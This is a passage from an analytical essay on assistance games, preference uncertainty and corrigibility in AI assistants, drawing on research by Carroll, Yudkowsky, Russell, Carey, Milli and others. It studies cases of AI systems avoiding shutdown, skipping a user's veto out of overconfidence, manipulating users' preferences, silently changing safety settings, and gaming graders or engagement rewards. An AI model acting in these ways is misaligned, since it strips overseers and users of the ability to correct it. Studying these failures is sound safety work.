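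In the two-player game, the user has no reason to lie about her preferences, because she and the assistant share a reward. But someone who shares an assistant with other people may gain by exaggerating. Suppose Ann would gain 3 from a morning meeting and Ben would gain 5 from an afternoon one. An assistant that compares how much they say they care will choose the afternoon, unless Ann claims that the morning is worth 10 to her. If the organiser decides instead, Ann no longer has a reason to exaggerate to the assistant, but the assistant may not learn that Ben cares more. Williams and colleagues mention a more hostile possibility, that some users might deliberately reward harmful behaviour to train a model towards it.

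### Preferences that change when someone asks

Sometimes a user has no settled preference to report. A user who has never thought about stopovers may start to mind them once the assistant asks. The proponents' reply about distorted answers does not apply here, because it assumes that θ was fixed before the conversation. If the conversation changes θ, someone has to decide whether the user's earlier or later preferences count.

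Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study manipulation with a model in which a person's reward function can change and the AI can influence it. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at the time, the total score for showing him conspiracy theories is zero after two steps and positive from the third.

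If the system scores every step by Bob's original preferences, it never shows him any. But if he started out as a believer, the same system would keep him believing and try to win him back if he began to doubt. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one even though he is unhappy.

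These examples complicate the earlier proposal to score whole conversations instead of single replies. Over a longer horizon, influencing the user has more time to raise the score, as it does with Bob. But Carroll and colleagues show that a system that optimizes only for the next step may choose clickbait, because the user's loss of trust comes later.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and finds that each could either reward unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often clarifying questions change what people want. The effect is probably small for questions about what a request meant, since a user who asks an assistant to sort some emails already knows which ones she means. Questions about what she values may be part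 of how she makes up her mind, and she may welcome that.

### Steering without asking

An assistant that asks few questions can also steer its user, because it has to fill the gaps in her request with defaults. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), when a chatbot presented one option as the existing arrangement, the share of people choosing a particular way of dividing a budget rose from 14% to 51%. In a choice between colleges, one college's share rose from 53% to 70%, while choices between moderate-risk and high-risk options barely changed. In the bookshop experiment, putting sponsored books first in the chat also made little difference by itself. So the effect of a default varies a good deal with the choice and how the assistant presents it.

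A silent assumption can be worse than a leading question, because users can't object to a choice they don't know was made. This supports OpenAI's advice to state assumptions. Fixed defaults are the same for everyone, so outsiders can find and criticise them. Questions tailored to each user are harder to check, as the model that targeted 2% of users illustrates.

Following instructions doesn't protect users if the instructions themselves are manipulative. The chatbots in the bookshop promoted sponsored books because Salvi and colleagues told them to. If an assistant ranks developers' instructions above users', a shop could give it the same instruction unless a higher rule forbade it.

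### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to word questions neutrally, as Zheng and colleagues' experiment did by giving a benefit and a drawback for each option. Evaluators can also check whether an assistant treats its options evenly. In the bookshop, chatbots told to persuade wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another, although the difference was only 29 for those told to hide their intent. Balanced questions take longer to read, and some options shouldn't be presented evenly. A user who is about to delete something permanently needs a clear warning, even if it makes her less likely to go ahead.

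A user can read a stated assumption in seconds, but disclosure does little to protect her from an assistant that is trying to persuade her. In the bookshop study, the warning and labels reduced the share of readers who chose sponsored books by less than six percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

A more radical remedy is to base the assistant's goal on preferences it can't influence. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to pursue whatever goal someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't rig that goal, but if its goal were whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it could write the goal itself. They also propose using the goal that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. In the career simulation, where the mother always says "banker", an agent designed this way went straight for the money and scored 9.9. The ordinary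 agent scored 9.5 because it had to go and ask her first, even though it could already predict her answer.

With a real user, someone would have to work out what she would have wanted in a conversation that never happened. She might also be unable to change her mind by talking to the assistant. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore this and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what she wants now, and if it agrees, her earlier instruction was useless. In the similar case of the chocolate fondant, OpenAI advises the assistant to check once and then do as the user says, which adds one question and leaves the decision with her.

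Developers could instead limit the assistant's influence directly. The strictest limit would require a user's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the assistant. Under that limit, the assistant can do nothing in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider. They also propose a softer limit, which allows influence only if the user would rate the result at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences she might come to have. A tutor who gets a student to enjoy algebra might pass this test. But the limit blocks the assistant if the user would prefer inaction under even one of those sets, so in Bob's case the assistant again does nothing.

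For everyday requests, it would be more practical to forbid the assistant only from lying, inventing a choice or secretly withholding an option to learn what the user wants. This would forbid the trick with the disguised machine, so the user would have to answer a few more questions about her computing jobs.

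## What happens when the assistant is wrongly sure

An assistant that never lies to its user or steers her answers can still become sure of something false about her. In an assistance game this is worse than an ordinary mistake, because the assistant's doubt is its reason to ask questions and to let her stop it, and it loses that reason if it becomes sure too early.

### How a belief becomes too narrow

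The simplest cause of false certainty is that the assistant never considered what the user actually wants. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each intent, so an intent that starts at zero stays there whatever the user does. Suppose a user designs marketing emails for a living and wants to keep the good ones in a folder as examples. The assistant considers only two intents, clearing the whole folder and deleting lapsed offers, and thinks them equally likely. If she wants everything cleared, it expects her to retrieve any given message from the bin with probability 0.01, by mistake. If she wants only lapsed offers deleted, it expects a probability of 0.03, because it sometimes misjudges which offers have lapsed. She then retrieves five messages in a row. Each retrieval triples the odds in favor of lapsed offers, which reach 243 to 1, so the assistant becomes 99.6% sure that she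 wants only those deleted.

On that reading, five in a row had a probability of about two in a hundred million. Bayes' rule compares the listed intents only with one another, so a terrible explanation can look certain when the alternative is even worse. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which a self-modifying system discards concepts such as consent because they don't improve its score. It then treats people's corrections about consent as noise or isolated exceptions.

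A wrong user model can have the same effect even when the right intent is on the list. In the off-switch example, the assistant assigned a probability of 0.2 that the user still needed something in the folder. Suppose it assumes that a user who needed something would say so nine times in ten. She says nothing, so it lowers the probability to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2%. If people actually say so only one time in ten, her silence is weak evidence and the probability should still be about 18%.

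The assistant may also misread what she does because it assumes she is acting as though nobody were watching. Suppose half of the 40 messages in the folder are lapsed offers, and she deletes one of these herself. A user who wants only lapsed offers gone would pick that message with probability 1/20, and one who wants everything gone would pick it with probability 1/40. If the assistant began 90% sure that she wants everything gone, it is still 82% sure afterwards, even though she did exactly what a user who wants only lapsed offers gone should do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls this an inference ceiling. When the best action for the user's true goal is also a best action for another goal, seeing it can't make the assistant certain of the true goal, however rational the user is.

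Finally, the assistant may count the same evidence twice. Suppose the user complains that she is drowning in email, and an hour later that her inbox is a nightmare. Each remark is 3.5 times as likely from someone who wants the folder cleared as from someone who doesn't. The assistant starts out 80% sure that she wants it cleared, which is odds of 4 to 1. If it treats the remarks as independent, the odds become 4 × 3.5 × 3.5 = 49 to 1, or 98%. But if both remarks came from the same bad morning, the second adds no evidence, and the odds should be 14 to 1, or about 93%. After two more complaints of this kind, the assistant would be 99.8% sure when it should still be about 93% sure.

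### What overconfidence does to deference

In the off-switch example, an assistant that was 80% sure the deletion was good had reason to defer until the user's error rate ε reached 33%. If the assistant is instead 98% sure and nothing else changes, acting is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4 and deferring is worth 9.8 − 10.2ε. Acting is then better than deferring once the user errs more than about 4% of the time.

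Suppose she errs 10% of the time. The assistant that is 98% sure expects a value of 9.4 from deleting the messages and 8.78 from deferring to her, so it deletes them without asking. But if the evidence justifies only 80% confidence, deleting is actually worth 4 and deferring 6.8. The assistant's overconfidence leads it to skip her veto when the veto would be most useful.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned in *The Off-Switch Game* that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct. Benavoli and colleagues add that a machine that relies on a single estimate, with no uncertainty about it, refuses to defer to an imperfect human even if the estimate is wrong, just as a machine with perfect knowledge would. They also assume that both players know the prior, which they think is unlikely in real applications, and they leave open how much their results depend on this assumption.

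### An assistant with nothing left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limitation of their original game, in which the robot can learn about the human's wishes only by letting her decide. If the robot has other sources of information, it may do better to disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

Suppose the user's old messages would settle whether she still needs anything in the folder. For the assistant that started at 80%, reading them and then deciding alone is worth 8, the same as deferring to a user who never makes mistakes and more than deferring to one who does. It is also a good policy if the assistant interprets the messages correctly.

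Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that it would. He calls his objection the problem of fully updated deference, and *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out his side of a short debate with Russell. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The assistant pursues whatever its prior and user model would conclude from the evidence, which need not be what people really want.
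2. Nobody knows how to write a prior and a user model that would arrive at what people really want, even with unlimited evidence.
3. A capable assistant can collect the evidence it needs while it stays switched on.
4. Once further evidence is not worth collecting, it averages over its remaining doubts and pursues the average like a fixed goal.
5. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down even while it is still unsure.

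In the essay's example, an AI thinks people want one of three products, which are blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to switch it off, which rules out blue. Suppose the right product is worth 100 and anything else is worth nothing. If the AI picks one of the remaining two, the expected value is 50. If it lets people switch it off and pursue their wishes less efficiently, the expected value is perhaps 60, so shutdown looks better, as the off-switch argument predicts. But the AI could also stay on, find out which of the two products people want, and make that one, for a value of nearly 100. If people want none of the three, shutdown is the only good option, but the AI can't tell this from its own figures.

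Russell replied that an AI could be certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every better one. He said designers should start from a weak prior, which rules out very little. As long as more evidence might come, the AI would act cautiously and ask permission. It would even ask before staying to observe if its presence might do harm, for instance by blocking a railway line. He added that a small error in the prior would be tolerable. If the prior excluded people's true goal but included one that would give them 99.9% of the value, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts.

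Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't have to be certain to stop learning. It stops when, in his words, "information value has dropped below cost of information". He also expects that any rule people now know how to write will end up far from human values, not just 0.1% away.

Russell's figure measures how good the outcome would be, so using it assumes the point Yudkowsky disputes. Two goals can imply the same choice in nearly all of a person's past decisions but very different choices in a new situation. Russell's stronger argument is that a method for learning preferences is easier to write than the preferences, much as an algorithm for square roots is easier to write than the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepts this but says that nobody has such a method. He adds that a perfect method would make correction unnecessary, but an AI with a slightly faulty one would still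 refuse correction.

They largely agree about what happens if the prior excludes everything close to the truth. In his reply, Russell gives up the hope that uncertainty would make an assistant correctable whatever else its designers got wrong, because they also have to get the prior roughly right.

The argument applies best to AI that is much more capable than the people overseeing it. An email assistant can't learn everything relevant about its user and usually has no way to resist her. But a milder version still applies, because the assistant's incentive to defer shrinks as it learns more about her, whether or not its conclusions are right.

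### A reward function with the wrong sign

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* argues that a bug could remove a system's incentive to defer, even if the system isn't superhuman. The theorem about deference assumes that the system has the correct posterior over θ. An error in its prior, reward function or code can make that posterior wrong, and if the system doesn't account for the error, more evidence won't correct it. People need an off switch for when their other precautions fail, so an incentive to defer that depends on those precautions is a poor substitute.

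In one of his examples, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1 in either case, and a risky action is worth

2 − 52θ

so it gains 2 if θ is 0 and loses 50 if θ is 1. In one system out of ten, the programmers have typed a plus sign for the minus, so the system values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. Learning about θ makes this worse, because the system is keenest on the action when it has correctly learned that θ is 1.

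A faulty system encounters this value of θ in 5% of cases. The loss of 50 reduces the expected value by 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in all the other cases together. Letting her order a shutdown halfway through doesn't help, because the system assigns a value of 0 to stopping and 54 to continuing.

Suppose the programmers instead hard-code the system to stop when told. The human can then recommend the safe action and shut the system down if it does anything else. Nine systems in ten work and give her 1, while the faulty one gives her 0, so she averages 0.9. But if the system can bypass her chance to stop it, the faulty version does so and she again suffers the large loss.

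Carey also tried rewarding the system for shutting down. With a large reward, the working systems shut down too, and nobody gained anything. With a reward equal to what the system expected from carrying on, it avoided shutdown if doing so would gain it even a tiny amount, and accepted shutdown if avoiding it would lose a tiny amount.

### Reasons the assistant has left out

Carey's bug is an extreme case, but an assistant may also be wrongly sure because it has left out something the user cares about. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a human, infers from them how she weighs the features of her options, and decides whether to obey. If the robot's model is correct and she sometimes makes mistakes, it can do better than a robot that always obeys, because it learns to recognise her mistakes.

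The researchers then simulated robots with the wrong list of features. Robots whose lists left out features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had obeyed every order. Robots whose lists included unnecessary features obeyed more than a robot with the correct list, but still did better than if they had obeyed every order.

Suppose a traveller orders a flight that is slower and more expensive than another because the airline lets her take her cello into the cabin. Her assistant considers only price and duration, and assumes that everyone prefers less of each. No weighting of the two could make her choice the best, so the assistant treats the order as a mistake and books the other flight. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that acts on its estimate of her preferences never follows an order that none of the preferences it considers would justify. If the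 assistant also considered the airline, it could find a reason for the order. If it also considered something irrelevant, such as the aircraft's colour, it would have one more possible reason for whatever she chose and would overrule her less often.

Designers should therefore err towards including too much, though the assistant then has more to learn before it can improve on her orders.

Milli and colleagues found a different trade-off when the robot misjudged how careful the human was. The misjudgment changed the behaviour of a robot that used its full posterior over the human's preferences, which is the best method when the model is correct. It did not affect a robot that ignored the prior and used the single set of preferences that best fitted the human's orders. This simpler robot was also at least as likely as any other to follow the human's first order.

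That seems to conflict with Benavoli and colleagues' finding that machines with a single best estimate never defer. But Milli's robot already has the order when it makes its estimate, so the estimate tends to fit the order. In the off-switch game, deferring means waiting for a decision the human hasn't made yet, and a single estimate gives the machine no reason to wait.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks how often it would have followed the human's order if it had acted on its model, given that order alone. If it would have disobeyed too often, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped robots whose models were missing features and did not harm the others.

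Carey objects that a robot can pass the test and still be badly wrong. If an email assistant can't tell archiving from deleting, it will record both as "removing", predict the user's orders perfectly, and then delete messages she would have archived.

### What the remedies give up

The most direct way to handle a missing intent is to broaden the prior. Carey points out that reasoning over every possible set of values is computationally infeasible, so developers would need approximations, which can also contain errors. Reserving some probability for "none of these" takes less computation. In the email designer example, suppose the assistant gives this category a probability of 1% and gives a user in it a 0.2 probability of restoring a given message. After five restored messages, "none of these" has a probability of more than 99%. This indicates that the assistant has misunderstood her, but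 it doesn't show what she wants, so the assistant has to stop and ask. Developers also have to choose the 0.2 without knowing what the category contains.

Another remedy is to treat the user's stated objective as evidence of what she wants instead of as a definition of it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She forgets that it might meet lava. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive straight through the lava. Theirs assumes that

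P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the stated objective would produce in the situations she had in mind. None of these contained lava, so an engineer who dreads lava and one who doesn't mind it could have written the same reward function. Having read it, the robot still doesn't know what she thinks of lava, and it plans for the worst of the plausible objectives.

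In simulations on small maps, this robot mostly avoided lava, even in a version where it couldn't recognise lava directly. It did less well when the reward depended on a program that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the engineer's wishes were harder to infer from terrain that had already been classified.

A chat assistant could reason in the same way. Suppose a user, with newsletters in mind, tells it to keep her inbox below 100 messages, and then 60 emails arrive from her solicitor. She would probably have given the same instruction however much she cared about her solicitor's emails, so the instruction isn't evidence that she wants them removed.

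In the formula, β represents how good the robot assumes the engineer is at designing rewards. In one of the paper's approximations, it acts as a count of imaginary demonstrations from her, so a developer who sets it too high in effect counts the same evidence many times. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones (for example, it would drive around a giant pot of gold) and that the prior must include something close to the true objective. They also assume that the engineer's errors are independent, whereas real people tend to forget the same kinds of thing repeatedly.

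Planning for the worst can also be useful on its own when an assistant doesn't know how confident to be. Suppose it thinks the probability that deletion is good lies between 80% and 98%, and the user errs 10% of the time. At 80%, the worst case, acting is worth 4 and deferring 6.8, so it defers. Compared with acting, this loses 0.62 if the right probability was 98% and gains 2.8 if it was 80%. But someone has to choose the range, and the choice can change the decision. With a range of 95% to 98%, acting is worth 8.5 in the worst case and deferring 8.45, so the assistant bypasses the user.

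The choice of reference point also matters. In the lava experiments, a very unsure robot tends to stay where it is if staying still always counts as zero reward. A cautious chat assistant could similarly end up doing nothing.

Developers can also still have the assistant infer what people want when it interprets requests, but add a fixed rule that it stops or asks when told to, whatever it has inferred. The rule does worse whenever the assistant is right and the person is wrong. On the same figures, though, it does better on average if more than about 18% of the occasions when the assistant is 98% sure are cases where it should be only 80% sure. Carey would put the rule in a module small enough to verify and able to override everything else. The system must also have no reason to remove the module and some small reason to keep it. He thinks such a system is feasible, but his examples show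 that the incentives are easy to get wrong.

### Are language models too sure of what users want?

The value of such a rule depends on how often assistants are overconfident. A well-calibrated system is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% sure. Researchers have measured calibration in language models mostly with factual questions, and the results may not carry over to judgments about what a user wants. A model could be well calibrated on geography and still be far too sure that a user who asks for "somewhere warm" means a beach.

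The training that turns a model into an assistant seems to make it overconfident about facts. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six recent open models on three benchmarks, using three ways of asking for confidence. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests, harmed calibration. The chat format harmed it further, because models were up to 26% more confident in their own answer than in an identical answer from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

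An assistant also produces its own interpretation of a request, so it might favour that interpretation in the same way, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't test this. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tests factual accuracy and leaves out subjective advice and creative writing, the tasks where the right answer depends most on the user. It also warns that a model's stated confidence may be a learned way of talking rather than a sign of its internal uncertainty.

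The closest evidence about intent comes from assistants that remember their users. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) uses more than 8,000 preferences to test whether models can tell when a remembered preference applies to a simulated user's vague request. In one example, the model recommends fast music because of a remembered taste, even though the user currently needs something else. The study found widespread over-personalisation, with models applying preferences where they didn't belong.

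Part of the reason may be how developers supply the memories. According to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), deployed assistants often receive all their memories as a flat list, whether or not each one is relevant to the request. Such a list could also encourage double counting, because an assistant that saves its guess about a user as a fact may later treat the note as new evidence for the guess.

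Memory can also make an assistant more inclined to agree with its user. In tests reported in *Beyond Similarity* (2026), agents without memory were sycophantic 19.3% of the time on average, and agents with memory about 37.5% to 44.9% of the time. Remembering that a user liked speed or tolerated risk could also lead an agent to change safety settings without telling her, including whether it needed approval before a step and whether she could undo the step afterwards. This resembles the failure in the off-switch example, because the agent uses a general belief about the user to remove her chance to object in a particular case.

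Other assistants make too little use of what they remember. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and found that they often recalled a preference accurately but failed to act on it, especially in matters of health and emotion. The size of this gap between recall and action is uncertain because the users were synthetic and the judges were language models. Still, the result suggests that memory doesn't simply make models more confident about everything.

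None of these studies directly measured calibration about intent. A model may apply an old preference because it is too sure that the preference still holds, or because it learned in training that people like personal touches. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asks users which of several uses of memory they prefer in a response. This should help developers avoid intrusive personalisation, but a user can like a response based on a lucky guess.

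Dong and colleagues' guessing tasks, where the model was better calibrated about animals than about diseases, come closest to a direct measurement. Both tasks had a fixed list of possible answers, which most requests lack. For ordinary requests, researchers could have a model assign probabilities to several readings, including "none of these", and then ask the people who wrote the requests what they meant. Repeating the test with and without memory, and before and after instruction tuning, would show whether either makes the model overconfident.

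## Whether a trained language model can be given this uncertainty

Even a well-calibrated model may not use its estimates when it decides whether to ask, act or stop. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and first author on *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, has a related worry, which is his main reason for not working on assistance games. He doesn't expect them to work as a solution if advanced AI comes from scaling up deep learning, the method behind today's language models. He still thinks they are a good framework, and would be more eager to develop them if advanced AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search.

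In an explicit planner, a programmer writes down the possible goals, their probabilities and the rule for choosing an action. In deep learning, an automatic procedure adjusts a network, in effect searching a huge range of possible programs for one that performs well on the training inputs. The safety argument applies only if that program keeps several hypotheses about what people want and narrows them down as it learns more. Shah argues that nobody knows how to make training find such a program. Developers constrain only what the program does on the training inputs, and many programs that work differently inside produce the same outputs on those inputs.

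Suppose a developer trains an email assistant in thousands of simulated inboxes, and the best policy in all of them is to ask before deleting anything for good. At least three programs would score equally well:

- One estimates what the user wants and asks when her answer could change its plan.
- One asks whenever it is about to use the delete command.
- One seeks high marks from the grader, and asks because asking earns them.

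A user then tells the assistant to set her mail server to keep messages for only 30 days, which would erase ten years of email overnight. The program that estimates what she wants asks whether she has copies. The program that watches for the delete command changes the setting, because doing so doesn't use that command. The program that seeks high marks may do either, depending on whether it expects a grader to notice.

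### What the objection threatens

The objection weakens the off-switch argument most, because that argument covers only machines whose choices depend on their uncertainty. If a network leaves its switch alone for some other reason, such as a habit it picked up in training, developers can't use the theorem to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. The objection also undermines the plan to build in uncertainty as a mechanism, at least for a network trained as a whole, because developers can't choose the mechanism.

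The standard of conduct still applies, because evaluators can check it by observing the assistant's behavior. Rewarding an assistant according to a goal hidden from it may still make it more helpful, as it did in Minecraft.

The objection doesn't favour instruction-following either, because a model trained to accept shutdown may also have failed to learn the general rule. Shah adds that trying to solve this problem leads to many of the research questions that others in the field already work on. But assistance games do lose an advantage, because they seemed to give a reason to expect deference in situations nobody had tested, and for a trained network only experiments can show whether to expect it.

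### Rewarding what a question leads to

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how a developer could adapt their Minecraft game to chat. The user and the assistant take turns writing messages until the user ends the conversation. The developer collects many task descriptions in plain English, and each conversation has one as its hidden intent. One language model plays a user with that task, perhaps after extra training on real chats. Another reads the description and judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task. For programming, the hidden intent could be a set of tests, some of which the simulated user can't see, so the assistant would gain by fixing bugs the user would never have noticed.

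In this design, the judge would still give a low mark to an assistant that fooled the user, but this helps only if the judge is harder to fool than the user. The judge is also a language model, so the problem with ratings may recur in its marks. Laidlaw and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, but other researchers had already built and tested most of its parts.

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, gave a small language model everyday requests, such as which wine goes with steak, from simulated users whose personal details it couldn't see. GPT-4, which could see the details, wrote an ideal answer to each request. The model held ten short conversations with each user, and the researchers scored each conversation by

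log P(ideal answer | request, conversation)

where P is the probability that the original model assigns to the ideal answer. They trained the model on the highest-scoring conversation for each request, then repeated the process. After two rounds, its answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks.

Some of what the model learned had little to do with the particular user. Its questions became more useful even when a different persona answered them, although the ideal answer stayed much less likely than with the right persona. Training the model only on its questions made it worse at answering, so the researchers also had to train it on its own answers to keep it from asking questions indefinitely.

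In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) give more direct support to the argument against rating single replies. In their scheme, a rater answers the model's clarifying question, sees the model's next reply, and then chooses between the question and an immediate answer. If both work equally well, the rater chooses the immediate answer. They simulated the raters and used factual questions to which different people expected different answers. Three models trained this way, which always asked first, scored between 33 and 37 out of 100 for matching the expected answers. The same models scored between 28 and 31 when the ratings came from a reward model that had learned from single replies.

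Part of the benefit of asking may come from how the user was simulated. With one of the models, always asking raised the score from 25 to 38 even on questions with a single accepted answer, where there was no ambiguity to resolve. The simulated user had access to the expected answer. The researchers discarded its replies only if they contained that answer word for word, so the remaining replies could still include hints that a real user who didn't know the answer couldn't give.

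Zhang and colleagues let a model choose whether to ask a clarifying question. It was only slightly better than chance at recognising which questions people had labelled ambiguous (53.7%, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate). It was better at recognising when it could safely answer at once (61.9%, compared with 55.4%).

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead. They scored each possible reply by simulating how the conversation might continue and averaging

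task success − length penalty + engagement score

over the simulated continuations. In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model wrote one that also removed punctuation and common words, which she hadn't asked for. The trained model first asked what she wanted. A judge of single replies preferred the hasty program, while the look-ahead score favoured the question. This is the bias that Laidlaw and colleagues had inferred from the way developers collect ratings, though it is only one case.

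Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with an assistant. Compared with the original model, their trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. On a separate set of questions it hadn't been trained on, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Training therefore made the model ask much more often, but its requests were hardly a better sign of ambiguity. If half of all questions were ambiguous, about 66% of the trained model's requests would have been about ambiguous ones, compared with about 63% of the original model's.

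The engagement score may have contributed to this. A language model assigned the score by judging how interactive the conversation was, so the assistant could earn reward by asking a question whether or not it needed the answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes a stricter reward, based on how much the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. The assistant would get no reward for a question that taught it nothing, but it could still be rewarded for getting answers that don't affect what it does.

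A developer can also leave out the simulated user. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained models to list the possible readings of a request with an answer for each. Training rewarded the models for covering the valid answers when a request was ambiguous and for not inventing alternatives when it was clear. The user can then see the model's readings, but not the probability it assigns to each.

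None of these rewards requires a model to weigh several intents before it replies. A model could do well in *STaR-GATE* by learning to ask about diet whenever a user requests a recipe. The training methods that use simulated users also build a model of the user into the network, where nobody can read or correct it. For example, if the simulated users always mention what they need, the assistant may learn to take a user's silence about something as consent to it.

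### Users who are harder than the simulation

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* compares what assistants learn from different simulated users. The researchers trained one assistant with a language model that was only told to play a user, and another with a model that had learned to imitate real users' messages. In conversations with the role-playing model, the first assistant appeared to improve a great deal, with its score rising from 69 to 89 out of 100.

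In a writing study with 283 participants, people preferred the assistant that had practised with a role-playing model over the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, about what chance would give. The assistant that had practised with the more realistic simulator, a model imitating real users, won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained one. The researchers attribute the weaker result to the role-playing model being too cooperative and predictable, whereas people phrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. On a benchmark drawn from real conversations, adding personalities such as "impatient" to the role-playing model helped but didn't close the gap. Using a larger role-playing model made no significant difference, while a larger model imitating real users produced a better assistant.

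Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing model, and their assistant did help real people with similar writing tasks. They trained a larger assistant and rewarded it differently, so it is hard to say why the results differ. Still, an assistant can improve a lot with simulated users and not at all with people. That is a problem for the result in *STaR-GATE*, because Andukuri and colleagues used only other role-playing models to test whether the improvement carried over.

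The 58% also measures only which reply participants liked better at each turn. Nobody checked which assistant got them closer to what they wanted. For a personal statement, liking a reply and being helped by it may be nearly the same, but people could prefer the replies of an assistant that manages their files even while it loses files they need.

### Keeping the list of goals outside the network

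If developers can't control how a network represents its uncertainty, they can put the uncertainty in an ordinary program around it, as the question-asking system REVOIR does. Ma and colleagues did this for a shopping assistant and a simulated household robot. Their system, called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), works as follows:

1. After some conversation, a language model proposes sets of goals that the user might have, adding to or refining the existing ones.
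2. The model compares pairs of sets and says which is likelier, or that both are likely or both unlikely. To save time, the system compares only 30% of the possible pairs.
3. The program gives each set a win rate. Every set starts with one point for winning and one for losing. A clear win or loss adds two points, and a tie adds one.
4. It discards sets that have lost too often. Sets with a win rate of at least 85%, and enough comparisons to make the rate reliable, go to a language model that chooses the next action, which may be to keep talking.

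A set that clearly wins its first three comparisons has seven points for winning and one for losing, or 87.5%, which is enough to act on. After one clear loss, it would need eight clear wins to reach a high enough percentage.

The uncertainty here is explicit, but win rates are not posterior probabilities, which for two conflicting goals could add up to no more than 100%. In the email example, "clear everything" and "delete only lapsed offers" could both score above 85% by beating less plausible goals and tying with each other. The program would then pass both along as sufficiently likely, even though they conflict and the assistant should ask the user which is right.

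Ma and colleagues compared the system with an assistant that simply read the whole conversation before each action. They also tried a simpler version of their own, which kept the list of goals but asked a language model to pick the likeliest instead of calculating win rates. These are the average scores that people gave the results:

| Assistant | Shopping | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole conversation | 65% | 44% |
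| Keeps a list and picks the likeliest goals | 77% | 62% |
| Keeps a list and calculates win rates | 75% | 63% |

Keeping a list of goals helped a lot, but calculating win rates made little further difference. The list may have helped partly by keeping the system organised. In the robot tasks, the assistant without a list often got stuck repeating itself as the conversation grew longer. These were small models, and a stronger one might need a list less. The full system took about 14 minutes for a robot task instead of 4.

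The user model in this system is the language model's own estimate of which goals fit a conversation. Ma and colleagues tested the system on users that another language model simulated from written profiles. Real people only scored the results, so the study doesn't show how well the system works with real users. But if the system misunderstands a user, a developer can check its list of goals to see whether the user's goal was missing or ranked too low.

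Shah's objection is weaker against this design, because a programmer has written down part of the reasoning. But a trained network still proposes the goals, compares them and chooses the action. It receives the likely goals as text, and nothing forces its choice to follow from them. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) links actions to goals more closely. It describes a module that has a language model state one possible goal at a time, propose next actions for that goal, and then score the actions separately. A program with such scores can check whether an action suits every likely goal before taking it. But the program controls less when a capable model does more of the planning internally.

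### Teaching a model to update its beliefs

A developer could instead write an exact Bayesian reasoner for a simple task, then train a language model to imitate it. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a flight-booking game. In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which one the user chose. After each round, the researchers test it on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers.

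The Bayesian reasoner keeps a probability for each of 624 possible sets of preferences and revises these probabilities after every choice. If a user picks a slow, cheap flight over a fast, expensive one, she may care about price, or she may like long flights. The reasoner treats both explanations as possible until a later choice distinguishes between them.

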